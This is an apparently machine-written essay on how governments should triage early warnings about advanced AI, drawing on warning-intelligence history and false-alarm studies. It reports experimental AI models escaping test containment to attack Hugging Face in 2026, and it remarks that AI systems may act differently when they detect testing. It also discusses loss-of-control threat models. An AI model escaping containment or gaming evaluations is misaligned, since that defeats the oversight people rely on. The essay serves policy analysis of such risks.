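# How institutions should triage early alarmist warnings about advanced AI

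## What a warning is and why early AI alarms are hard to judge

A warning is a message to someone able to act that a harm may come and that action may be needed. Triage means sorting warnings by the attention and response each deserves, before anyone knows which are true. Governments have long sorted reports of enemy attack this way, and health and flood authorities do much the same with their own alarms. In 2026 a growing share of warnings concerns advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers and company heads have told governments that AI systems may soon take over the work of building better AI, and that people may lose control of the result. Some of the dates they give are only months away. Some of these warnings will surely prove wrong, at least about the date, but an institution cannot simply wait to find out which, because waiting is also a response and may be the worst one.

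Most of the vocabulary of warning comes from military intelligence. Cynthia Grabo's 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence* traces the specialty to the late 1940s, when the Berlin blockade and other early Cold War threats led analysts to list the activities that might precede an attack. Grabo spent 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, and much of the later writing on the subject builds on hers.

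### Warnings and forecasts

A warning is addressed to someone in particular, while a forecast says what is likely to happen, and sometimes when, without requiring anyone in particular to act. In *(Re)defining Warning*, a paper from the US intelligence agencies' own university, Johnathan Proctor (2023) reviewed the field's doctrine and scholarship and defined a warning as an explicit communication to a decision-maker or a close adviser that is meant to persuade. On this view, a report that an agency files in the hope that some minister will draw the right conclusion is not yet a warning.

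If people write warnings to persuade readers, they will use urgent wording whether the danger is large or small, so readers can learn little from the urgency alone.

Someone who warns also needs less confidence than someone who forecasts that an event is likely, since the forecaster has to think it more probable than not. Grabo writes that a judgment in early December 1941 that Japan had even a 10% chance of attacking Pearl Harbor would probably have prompted action to disperse the US fleet. A person who issued ten warnings about unrelated dangers, honestly putting each at 10%, should expect about nine to come to nothing, and might still have been right to issue all ten. So the fact that most of a person's warnings never came true doesn't by itself count against them, though it would if they had put each danger at 90%.

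Grabo argues for warning at low odds when the danger would be disastrous, but she still wants a reasoned judgment behind the estimated odds. She flatly rejects the belief that warning analysts exist to present the worst case, since an office that always did so would lose all credibility.

### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning comes early enough for countermeasures, but usually without a reliable date. Tactical warning comes when the event is under way or about to begin. In Grabo's military setting, enemy forces are by then already in motion or past recall, and ministers have no time to deliberate. Strategic warning may let a country prevent the conflict. It also makes tactical warning usable, because without it intelligence collectors may not know where to look, and commanders may ignore or misread the last-minute signal.

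The distinction between tactical and strategic warning applies fairly well to AI. A security team's report that AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one) are inside a company's network is a tactical warning. A claim that agents will be able to do the same to much of the internet next year is a strategic one. Nearly all early alarms about advanced AI are strategic, and the dates in strategic warnings are uncertain. An institution that won't act without a firm date is in effect waiting for a tactical warning, and by the time it gets one, most of the useful options will be gone.

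Proctor would rather drop both terms. Some definitions tie strategic warning to a fixed span, such as six months to two years ahead, which lets an office dismiss whatever falls outside its span or claim whatever falls inside. No single lead time suits every threat. Warning of a military attack may develop over months, while decisions about an emerging technology involve research, investment and budgets that people must settle years in advance. Proctor argues that judging whether a warning is timely requires knowing how fast the threat might develop and when the people responsible can decide. This is a good objection to definitions based on fixed spans, but a weaker one to Grabo's, which depends on what there is still time to do.

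Grabo holds that a warning is useless while it exists only in the analyst's mind. It has to reach the decision-maker, "he must know that he has been warned", and he must trust those who warn him enough to act. The second condition is easy to fail, because an official can read several reports that each mention a danger without realizing that anyone meant to raise an alarm. Grabo notes that intelligence services seldom issue one clear and final warning. They usually issue a series of reports and estimates, which may or may not grow more definite as signs accumulate.

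### Four outcomes, and one that the table leaves out

Once everyone knows whether the danger was real, an institution's response to a warning seems to fall into one of four cells.

| | The danger was real | The danger did not exist |
|---|---|---|
| **The institution acted** | Justified alarm | False alarm |
| **The institution did not act** | Missed warning | Justified calm |

A missed warning is a sound warning that was available but did not lead to adequate action. A false alarm is a warning of a danger that did not exist, even if everybody ignored it, but the table uses the label for cases where the institution spent resources on a response it did not need.

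The table works only in hindsight. People doing triage don't yet know the outcome, and most often they see only that the predicted date has passed without the event. The danger may never have existed, or the warning may have been a premature alarm, meaning that the date has passed but the mechanism, the causal story of why the harm would happen, may still be real. Grabo's example is the winter of 1939–40, when Hitler repeatedly postponed the attack on Western Europe and warnings that were valid when issued came to look false. An official filling in the table in March 1940 would have recorded several false alarms. Because the earlier warnings had come to look false, neither the French nor the Dutch alerted their forces for the attack of 10 May.

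Many AI warnings are dated forecasts, which claim that an event will happen by a stated time. If the date passes without the event, the alarm may have been false, or it may have been premature, with the event still to come. Much of the difficulty with AI warnings is that the two look the same the day after the date. An institution should stand down after a false alarm but keep watching after a premature one, perhaps more closely, since less time may remain.

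A justified alarm can be just as hard to recognise, because if the institution acts on it and the action works, the disaster doesn't happen. Grabo remarks that one can rarely prove that good forecasting averted a disaster, and that "a non-event attracts no attention". A count of alarms that no disaster followed will therefore include some that helped prevent one.

### Credence, base rate and likelihood ratio

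Words communicate probabilities poorly. Grabo reports that terms such as "possibly" and "probably" suggest quite different likelihoods even to people who have discussed the same evidence at length. Some offices tried to fix the meanings, defining "probable" as 60–90%, but met considerable resistance. Numbers are cruder than the judgments behind them, but they let people see where they disagree.

Credence is the probability that a person or institution gives to a claim. The base rate is how often warnings of a given kind have proved right. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

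A hypothetical water authority has received 100 reports of a failing dam, and inspectors found a real fault in 10 cases. This 10% base rate is a sensible starting credence for the next report. That report mentions fresh seepage at the foot of the wall. Seepage also appeared in 8 of the 10 correct reports (80%) and 18 of the 90 mistaken ones (20%), so the likelihood ratio is 4. Since 8 of the 26 earlier reports that mentioned seepage were correct, the authority should raise its credence from 10% to about 31%.

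People usually do the same calculation with odds, where one to nine multiplied by four gives four to nine. The rule is Bayes' theorem. Grabo recommends it to warning analysts chiefly because it makes them consider each piece of evidence separately and stops them from discounting the pieces they dislike.

At 31%, the dam is still more likely sound than not, but any competent authority would evacuate the people below it. If the engineer had written "it will fail by April" and April had passed without a failure, the authority would have learned more about the reliability of the engineer's dates than about the seepage.

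### Why AI is harder than an army at the border

The water authority had 100 files and a wall it could inspect. Military analysts have less to go on, but they can count an opponent's units and watch its supplies move, and from this they try to infer what its leaders have decided. Grabo thinks a massive, sudden build-up beyond any defensive need makes it probable, even highly probable, that the leaders intend to use it.

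With AI there may be no decision to reconstruct. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, point out that the classic surprises had a perpetrator with intent, whereas a technology can upset a government's assumptions without anyone meaning it to. An incident of July 2026 is close to the pure case. According to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), OpenAI reported that some of its experimental models had escaped the closed environments meant to contain them during tests, got onto the internet and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site that stores code. No general staff had drawn up a plan for that attack which a spy might have stolen. (Where the danger is a government or a criminal group using AI as a weapon, there is an adversary again, and the older methods fit better.)

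Warnings of an AI takeover have no track record to judge them by, because the event has never happened and the warnings mostly concern systems that did not exist until recently. An institution can borrow a base rate from a similar class of claims, but the estimate then depends on which class it chooses. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. These results are useful evidence about when AI will be able to do things, but they show very little about whether disaster follows. Someone who starts instead from the long history of failed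 predictions of doom will give the warnings a far lower initial probability.

A few companies also hold much of the best evidence. Progress is sometimes visible from outside. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, US policymakers were shocked but most AI researchers were not. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame officials' limited contact with researchers, since papers, patents and commercial activity had already shown the progress publicly. The warnings of late 2026 rest on how much AI is speeding up research inside the companies that build it, which is harder for outsiders to see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed this at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Its evidence included informal polls in the company's chat program, in which staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their own work. By October the reported speed-up had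 reached twelvefold. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, contrasts this with a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers how much computing power or headcount they would give up to use the newest AI instead of an older model. He calculates that their answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The two surveys asked different questions at different companies, and METR itself treated the polls as very loose evidence, but officials cannot take their own measurements to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

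Warnings are also harder to judge when the people giving them have a financial interest in AI. Some of the loudest in September 2026 came from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, all of whom sell AI. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. He meant it as a jibe, but the question is fair and has several possible answers. A company might gain from rules that burden its rivals more, or from a reputation for building frighteningly powerful products. Its head might also believe the warning. People who play down the risk can have a financial interest too. Jensen Huang, who agreed with Trump that there was too much alarm, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips used for AI.

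### The position in late 2026

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for slower development, partly because he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet", with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars or more if nobody put guardrails in place. Counted from publication, that period ends between March and September 2027.

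Trump answered on the Monday, in six social media posts. He called the danger a hoax, likened it to climate change and to the investigations of his links with Russia, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In terms of Grabo's conditions, the warning had reached the decision-maker and he clearly recognized it as a warning, but he did not trust the people who gave it.

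Within three weeks the official position had changed. Trump met the heads of AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord, under which the industry would in effect police itself. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office.

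Trump's announcement of the task force does not show that he accepted the warning. The first purpose he gave for it was to keep America in the lead, which someone who still thought the danger was a hoax could also want. He also promised that it would protect Americans' interests, but he did not say what powers it would have and outlined no oversight, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted the next day.

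Forecasters were also bringing their dates forward. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed things down. They meant, roughly, AI that a company would rely on instead of a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Within ten days, Croxton (2026) reported in the defence press, in *'I was seriously wrong'*, experts' view that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Tadepalli thought people were updating too quickly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of the new forecasts, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under one half. He concluded that, whoever is right, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when 2027 passes and nothing has happened.

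## Why warned governments were still surprised

Many leaders before Trump disbelieved a warning they received. Most governments caught unprepared by an enemy had some warning, and often it was good. *Strategic Surprise* (Gat, 2024) lists 13 attempts to open a war by surprise in the twentieth century, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. All 13 succeeded, even though the defenders could see the forces gathering before most of the land attacks.

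The list leaves out attacks that a government planned but called off because its target looked ready, and warning may have worked in those cases. Gat replies that an unbroken run of success among the attacks that went ahead is still astonishing. That is true, but the run can't be used to estimate how often warnings help. It does show that seeing the preparations is not enough to prevent surprise.

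### Pearl Harbor, 1941

American officers had imagined the attack on Pearl Harbor long before it happened. In Navy war games, the team playing Japan opened by attacking the base with carrier aircraft. In December 1940 Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval forces in Hawaii, wrote to the Navy's leaders that a war with Japan would probably begin with an air strike there.

In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) describes the last two weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor. On 27 November 1941 the Navy issued a war warning, but its analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to attack Malaya. Three days later Japan changed its radio call signs. Its carriers then kept radio silence while shore stations sent false traffic. Lieutenant Commander Edward Layton, a naval intelligence officer, took the silence to mean that the carriers were still in home waters. About an hour before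 the attack, two privates at a radar station reported aircraft approaching Oahu. The lieutenant on duty thought they were American B-17 bombers and told the privates to disregard them. He did not radio the planes to check.

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the founding work on surprise attack, explains such mistakes by distinguishing signals from noise. Signals are information that points to the coming attack, and noise is information that points elsewhere, whether by accident or because the enemy planted it. Before the attack, the two arrive mixed together and nearly every signal has a harmless explanation, so the signals stand out only afterwards. In terms of the dam example, an enemy who deceives well makes the evidence about as probable in peace as in war, which brings the likelihood ratio close to one.

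Besides the noise, secrecy kept some signals from officers who needed them, and better analysis could not have solved that. The Navy knew that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, often a sign that a country expects to leave its embassies within days. But both services had orders to tell as few people as possible, to protect their sources. The Navy did not tell the Army's intelligence staff in Hawaii, and the Army went on guarding against sabotage.

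Six months after Pearl Harbor, the Navy did much better. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* describes how codebreakers in Hawaii under Joseph Rochefort broke a key Japanese naval code and worked out that Japan was about to attack Midway Island. American planes sank four Japanese carriers in the battle.

### The Yom Kippur War, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Most of Israel's soldiers were reservists, so its defence depended on having time to call them up, and its planners counted on 48 hours of clear warning.

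Israeli intelligence worked from a set of assumptions known as "the Concept", which held that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft for long-range strikes and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from hitting back deep inside Egypt. Major General Eli Zeira, who headed Military Intelligence, therefore had his staff watch Egypt's airfields for signs of a large bombing campaign, which Egyptian doctrine called for at the start of a war. But Egypt had given up that plan because it expected to lose too many aircraft. It planned to send ground forces across the Suez Canal instead, so it could start a war without the bombing campaign Zeira was watching for.

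The alarm of the previous spring made matters worse. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024), a study comparing the 2023 attack with 1973, describes a large exercise in May in which Egyptian forces practised crossing the canal. King Hussein of Jordan and Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to Egypt's president who was also an Israeli agent, warned that the exercise was a cover for war. Israel went on a costly alert, known as Blue-White, but no attack came. Military Intelligence's secret system for listening to senior officials in Cairo, its "special means of collection", had correctly indicated that the exercise was not a cover.

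Zeira later used two parrots to illustrate the usual lesson, that people stop listening to someone who cries wolf. A red parrot predicts war every day and a blue one predicts peace. After thousands of peaceful days the blue parrot has a perfect record, but neither is worth believing, because each makes the same prediction whatever is happening. Its prediction therefore has a likelihood ratio of one and carries no information. Hussein and Marwan, by contrast, had warned about a particular exercise for particular reasons.

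The May alarm probably did more harm by raising trust in the listening system. Prime Minister Golda Meir later testified that knowing about the special means had made her confident that war was unlikely to start without warning. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, asked Zeira twice in the last days whether anything of interest had come over the Egyptian lines, and Zeira answered that they were completely quiet. But one correct all-clear in May couldn't show how often the system would miss a real attack. Silence might mean that Egypt was planning nothing, was keeping its plans off those lines, or was using them without the system picking it up.

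Other reassurance was just as weak. Egypt had held exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, and on 4 October it announced the release of 20,000 reservists. Israeli analysts thought Syria was massing troops because it feared an Israeli attack. According to Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*, American intelligence accepted the Israeli view that the movements were an exercise and passed it back to Israel, where Israel's own judgment looked like independent confirmation.

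Egypt attacked five months after the spring alarm, so the alarm was premature rather than false. It also helped later, because during the Blue-White alert the army had moved a reserve armoured brigade's camp closer to the front. In the week before the war, the army sent another brigade to the Golan Heights, raising the number of tanks there from 77 to 177, even though Military Intelligence still expected no war. Gat credits the two moves with saving the Golan. Commanders could see the Syrian forces and knew the Golan had no room for retreat, so they reinforced it without first settling what Syria intended.

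### Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023

In April 2022 Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, obtained a Hamas attack plan that became known as Jericho Walls. Under the plan, Hamas would begin with rockets, use drones to knock out the cameras and automated guns along the Gaza border, and send in gunmen on paragliders and motorcycles to seize outposts and villages and take hostages. The plan set no date for the attack. Several senior officers, including the head of Military Intelligence, were briefed, and intelligence leaders judged the plan far beyond Hamas's abilities. No report of it reached the defence minister or the prime minister.

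They already believed that Hamas was deterred and incapable of a large attack. As *Bringing Politics Back In* points out, the main evidence for deterrence was that Hamas had stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and another armed group in Gaza. Military Intelligence was confident in this reading, so it cut back its collection on Hamas's field commanders and moved staff elsewhere. Three junior people remained in the department responsible for warning of an invasion. These cuts removed most of the reporting that might have shown the belief was wrong.

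The border fence, which had cost over a billion dollars, added to the confidence. In a 2016 simulation, a few dozen attackers got through an earlier version, but nobody seems to have tested the new one. On the day of the attack, Hamas used cheap drones to disable the towers that carried the cameras' signals, so soldiers in the control rooms could not see the breaches.

Lookouts on the border, all young women, reported that Hamas was flying drones near the fence every day and had built a replica of an Israeli observation post to practise on. One soldier wrote to a superior that the exercises matched Jericho Walls, Hamas's attack plan, and that people should be warned now. Senior officers dismissed the activity as training.

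In late September some officers in Southern Command thought a limited attack so likely that they proposed striking first. The army's leaders refused, but they sent more infantry to the border, alerted the air force and called up reserve intelligence officers. When no attack came, the officers concluded that Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, had seen the reinforcements and decided against attacking. They took this as proof that Hamas was afraid, and the army moved forces away again. The officers may have been right about Sinwar, but if readiness had stopped the attack, that was a reason to stay ready.

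About two weeks later, at 11 p.m. on 6 October, a junior intelligence officer received signs that a Hamas commander was preparing a raid. Hundreds of phones in Gaza then switched to Israeli SIM cards. Senior officials held two conference calls. They considered the SIM cards a weak signal because Hamas had activated such cards before without attacking, and they concluded that Hamas was planning an exercise or, at worst, a small kidnapping. They sent a few special teams south and did not tell the prime minister. One of Unit 8200's technical systems was down from 11 p.m. until 5 a.m. The report of the fault apparently never reached the people on the calls, who may have been reassured by the lack of warnings from it.

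Gat is more forgiving of these officials than most. In *What explains the October 7 surprise?*, a 2025 book review for the Israeli research institute INSS, he notes that all armed forces keep plans for operations they never launch, and that Hamas had innocent reasons to train. Each reading was plausible, but officials made the mistake of testing each sign separately against a belief they held firmly. Suppose the chance of a major attack that week was 1%, and five signs had appeared, each twice as likely before an attack as at other times. If the signs were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 32 and raise the chance to about 24%. Real signs overlap, since any big exercise produces both drills and drones, so the true figure would be lower, but five weak signs together can still justify putting soldiers on alert at dawn.

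In INSS's *Strategic Surprise*, his 2025 reply to Gat, Avner Barnea also criticizes the officials for asking how likely an attack was but giving too little thought to the consequences of being wrong. Gat thinks the decision not to raise the alert on the border, for fear of exposing intelligence sources, was perhaps the most important single cause of the disaster.

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had received strategic warnings earlier in the year. In March and July the head of research at Military Intelligence wrote to him that Israel's enemies saw weakness in the turmoil over his plans to reform the courts, and in July the head of the Shin Bet, the internal security service, told him that war was coming. Netanyahu called the warnings exaggerated and made it known that he expected any future ones to include detailed information. He also had some excuse for confusion, because intelligence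 chiefs were warning him that Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas might all start a war while their own services maintained that Hamas was deterred.

Much of this account may change. On the third anniversary of the October 7 attack, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reported critics' fears that delay would mean lost evidence and confused testimony. New reports of earlier warnings were still appearing that day, according to *Netanyahu faces fresh scrutiny over pre-October 7th warnings* (The Irish Times, 2026). Egyptian intelligence has said it warned Netanyahu directly ten days before the attack, which he denies.

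### Ukraine, 2022

US and British intelligence warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine about three months ahead, and in the final days the Americans announced a date that was two days too early. Gat knows of no other case since 1900 in which an intelligence service gave such a warning of an opening attack. He first guessed that the Americans had a source near the top, and later found support for this in Bob Woodward's book *War*. According to Woodward, by late 2021 the Americans had information from inside the Kremlin about a decision that even Russia's foreign minister didn't yet know about. So they probably succeeded more because they learned of the decision itself than because they read troop movements better.

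Many governments still didn't believe the warning. France and Germany doubted that Vladimir Putin was serious, and Ukraine's own leaders refused to accept it almost until the invasion began. A former US intelligence officer wrote in The Cipher Brief that the heaviest sanctions and most of the weapons came only after Russian forces had crossed the border.

By the same writer's account, a large company did better. Its intelligence team, which the writer led, predicted the correct 24-hour window for the start of the war, and the company moved its people before the invasion. The writer is describing their own success, but the contrast with governments is still instructive. The company's decision was easier because it could move staff on its own authority and would lose little if no war came. A government that imposes heavy sanctions before an invasion needs its allies to agree and has to explain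 itself if the invasion never happens.

In the writer's view, sound warnings fail most consistently because nobody in governments or large companies is responsible for turning a warning into a decision. Incentives discourage action too. An official who acts on a warning that comes to nothing suffers visible personal consequences, whereas the blame for ignoring a sound warning is shared with colleagues and predecessors. Many officials also have little practice in deciding what to do when an analyst reports "high confidence".

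An intelligence service can know when a war will start and still misjudge how it will go. The Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* notes that Ukraine's resilience surprised the United States as well as Russia.

### Testing the explanations

Betts (1982) argues in *Surprise Attack* that the chief cause of surprise is disbelief among political leaders, since intelligence services usually do warn. Stalin had abundant warning of the German invasion in 1941 but thought he could avert it by avoiding anything that looked provocative. Netanyahu in the summer of 2023 and the European doubters of 2022 also fit this explanation well, but Meir and Dayan in 1973 do not. Dayan visited the northern front and insisted on reinforcements, and both leaders repeatedly questioned their intelligence chiefs in the days before the war, but the answers reassured them. Disbelief also can't explain Netanyahu's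 surprise on the last night before Hamas's attack, when nobody told him anything. Betts thinks that no country can prevent every surprise, so he puts much of his effort into making sure that existing forces can act quickly when one comes.

Ephraim Kam, an Israeli scholar, describes a surprise as an event that runs contrary to the victim's expectations, in which the victim misjudges when, where or how the attack will come. On this view, errors of perception come first, and organisations then keep them from being corrected. Both Israeli cases fit this pattern. In 2023 officers in the north argued freely about what Hezbollah intended, while in the south, where the attack came, everyone held the same view of Hamas.

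Gat objects that surprise attacks succeeded against both democracies and dictatorships, under every kind of intelligence service. If the outcome never varies, a particular bias or a badly designed office cannot explain it. This argument is strong on whether surprise happens but weaker on how much damage it does. Israel misread its enemy in both 1973 and 2023. In 1973 it had enough forces in the most dangerous place to hold on, but in 2023 it did not, and that difference came from people's decisions.

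*Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (Dahl 2013) compares failures with successes, which most of the literature does not do. Dahl finds that success takes precise tactical intelligence and leaders who are willing to act on it. He rejects the views that failures happen mainly because warnings get lost in noise or because analysts lack imagination. The US had both precise intelligence and willing leaders at Midway. Ukraine's leaders had a precise warning but did not believe it until very late. In September 2023, Israeli commanders were willing to act but lacked precise intelligence. They reinforced the border, then stood down when nothing happened.

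Of these accounts, Dahl's best separates the successes from the failures. It is less helpful as advice, because governments cannot get a source inside the Kremlin on demand. A leader could also take it as permission to ignore any vague warning, which is roughly what Netanyahu did.

Even a clear warning may not be enough. Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett, whose work Copple cites, conclude that US intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but that presidents and defence chiefs largely failed to recognise it because it conflicted with the policies they were pursuing. Langan Riekhof and Lin, however, write that American analysts detected a build-up before Tet but did not expect a major offensive during the holiday. If scholars disagree decades later about whether a warning was clear, an official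 at the time can hardly be sure of recognising a clear one. Copple once watched American officers argue for more than 90 minutes over what would count as unambiguous warning of a war, and they disagreed more at the end than at the start. Copple advises making plans that take effect on ambiguous warning.

*Bringing Politics Back In* describes how politics affects which assessments leaders question. Netanyahu discounted warnings that threatened his coalition's programme, but he never challenged the estimate that Hamas was deterred, which suited that programme. Leaders cannot question every assessment, but they could at least question the reassuring ones they most welcome more closely than the rest.

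### What carries over to AI

Langan Riekhof and Lin define a strategic technological surprise as a technological development that unexpectedly overturns core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. A government can foresee the development and still be surprised by its timing. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, at least five years earlier than US intelligence had expected. A government that expects AI to do the work of the best researchers, but not until the late 2030s, could be surprised in the same way if this happens sooner.

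A technology may surprise leaders even after a warning, because the warning came too early, seemed improbable, lost out to more urgent business or did not suit their agenda. These reasons apply to AI with little change, as does Zeira's mistake with the airfields. When DeepSeek released its R1 model, officials were surprised partly because they had assumed that the best AI required the best chips, which US export controls kept from China. DeepSeek's engineers had written software that got more out of weaker hardware, so counting chips was the wrong way to judge what they could build.

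Secrecy could do the same harm as it did in Hawaii, though this time companies hold the evidence. If an AI company, an outside evaluator and a government office publish similar estimates, officials need to know whether each made its own measurement or all three relied on the same one.

The parallel is weaker when the warning concerns a loss of control over AI rather than its use as a weapon. If nobody has decided to cause the harm, the kind of evidence that made the Ukraine warning so precise may never exist. The closest equivalent is probably a company's own test results, and an employee or evaluator with access to them. This makes Dahl's recipe harder to follow and Copple's advice to plan for ambiguous warning more important.

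Deliberate deception may also be less common, which should make some signals easier to read. But a company may want to hide a bad result, and an AI system may behave differently when it can tell someone is testing it.

A missed date also means something different for an AI warning than for a military one. An army massed on a border may go home, and Sinwar may have waited because he saw Israeli reinforcements. A government's preparations do not deter AI research in the same way. Companies might slow down in response to a warning, and someone should check whether they have. If they have not, the predicted capability is probably closer after the missed date than it was when the warning arrived.

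Institutions also need people who understand the danger before it comes. Bar distinguishes between surprises involving a known threat, from which an intelligence service can recover quickly, and surprises involving a threat nobody had considered. Before the Second World War, US signals intelligence had only a handful of people who could read Japanese, and after Pearl Harbor it could not quickly train more. Bar thinks extra money shortens such delays only slightly. People have already considered the danger of losing control over AI, but a ministry with nobody who can interpret a test result would recover as slowly as if they had not.

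Officials still need not believe every claim about AI. Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that many supposed breakthroughs turn out to be hype, and give cold fusion as an example. The officers who dismissed Jericho Walls erred in treating their doubt as conclusive, not in having it. As a result, nobody kept a modest defence in place in case they were wrong.

### Where a triage process can fail

A process for handling AI warnings needs a defence against each of these failures:

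1. Secrecy keeps the evidence from the people who judge the warning. With AI, the evidence may be a test result that a company has not published.
2. Analysts watch only the indicators that their own theory of the danger requires, such as supplies of the best chips, and the danger comes by another route.
3. Staff find a harmless explanation for each sign and nobody considers the signs together.
4. Two organisations appear to agree because one has repeated the other's judgment.
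5. Officials trust a safeguard or a monitoring system that has never faced a realistic test, or they treat its silence as evidence without checking that it works.
6. Senior people dismiss a report because of the rank of the person who sent it, or stop it before it reaches anyone who could act.
7. After an alarm comes to nothing, the institution stands down without asking whether the danger has gone, whether its own precautions helped, or whether the date was simply wrong.
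8. Leaders question unwelcome warnings closely and accept welcome reassurance as it stands.
9. The institution waits for a warning that nobody could dispute, without having agreed what such a warning would look like.
10. No named person has the job of turning a warning into a decision, and the people who might do it expect more blame for a needless precaution than for a disaster.

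## How often alarms prove false and what they cost

Officials who hesitate over a warning often fear a false alarm, and some false alarms have been very expensive. How justified this fear is depends partly on how often alarms prove false. Nobody has a good figure for warnings in general, but one study tried to estimate the rate for health and environmental regulation.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

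In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a collection of early warnings, such as those about asbestos, that governments had failed to act on. The editors also invited industry to send examples of needless precaution. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, they found none strong enough to include.

For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, their contribution to the agency's second collection, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases in which somebody claimed that a government had over-regulated a minor or non-existent danger. Most of the cases came from a handful of works, several of them by critics of regulation.

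Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. They took the evidence first from reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then from national agencies, and last from journal articles. They usually did not count a case as a false alarm if expert panels disagreed about it.

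| What the check found | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No government had regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics had considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was false | 4 | Saccharin |

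The US government required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, apparently by a mechanism that does not operate in people. American regulators delayed food irradiation for well over a decade because they feared it would harm consumers' health. Another false alarm led to the 1976 vaccination programme against swine flu. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture decided to have extra corn planted because it expected Southern corn leaf blight to destroy much of the harvest, as it had the year before. The blight did return but did far less damage, probably because of the weather, so even this confirmed false alarm was about a real danger.

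Hansen and Tickner started from critics' complaints, so their figure of four in 88, or less than 5%, measures how often the critics could prove their point, not the chance that a new alarm is false. Their list omits warnings that nobody disputed and scares too weak to be remembered.

The definition also leaves out many false alarms that an institution has to deal with. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was wrong, and for a time it led fewer British parents to vaccinate their children. Hansen and Tickner don't count it because no government restricted the vaccine. A triage office sees warnings before anyone has decided whether to regulate, so it would have to count the MMR scare.

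It was also much harder for a case to qualify as false than as real. Proving something harmless takes a great deal of evidence, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized how Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, had first applied the criteria for a real risk to the same 88 cases. Among other faults, Cox found that they treated ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes, and regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, so even a non-existent risk could count as real.

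The share of alarms that prove false depends heavily on which cases are counted. Of the 32 regulated cases that the study classed as plainly real or false, 4 were false, or about 13%. If the 11 unregulated alarms are all counted as false too, the share rises to 15 out of 43, or 35%. That figure is too high, because one of those alarms concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure women. Also counting every unsettled case as false brings the share to 63%.

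Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. The comparison is not fair, because the agency that published them favours precaution and had deliberately collected missed warnings for its first volume. Their list of alarms that critics had called false is more useful as a check on people who cite old scares to dismiss a new one. It includes the ozone hole, passive smoking and lung cancer, and global warming. In September 2026 Trump likened the danger from AI to climate change, which is one of the 28 alarms on the list that turned out to be real risks.

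In some fields a high rate of false alarms is normal. About three in four US tornado warnings are false, and the National Weather Service still issues them because sheltering for half an hour is a minor inconvenience. Officials therefore can't decide whether to act from the false alarm rate alone. They also need to weigh the downsides of acting, and the swine flu programme went wrong mainly because of those downsides.

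### Swine flu, 1976

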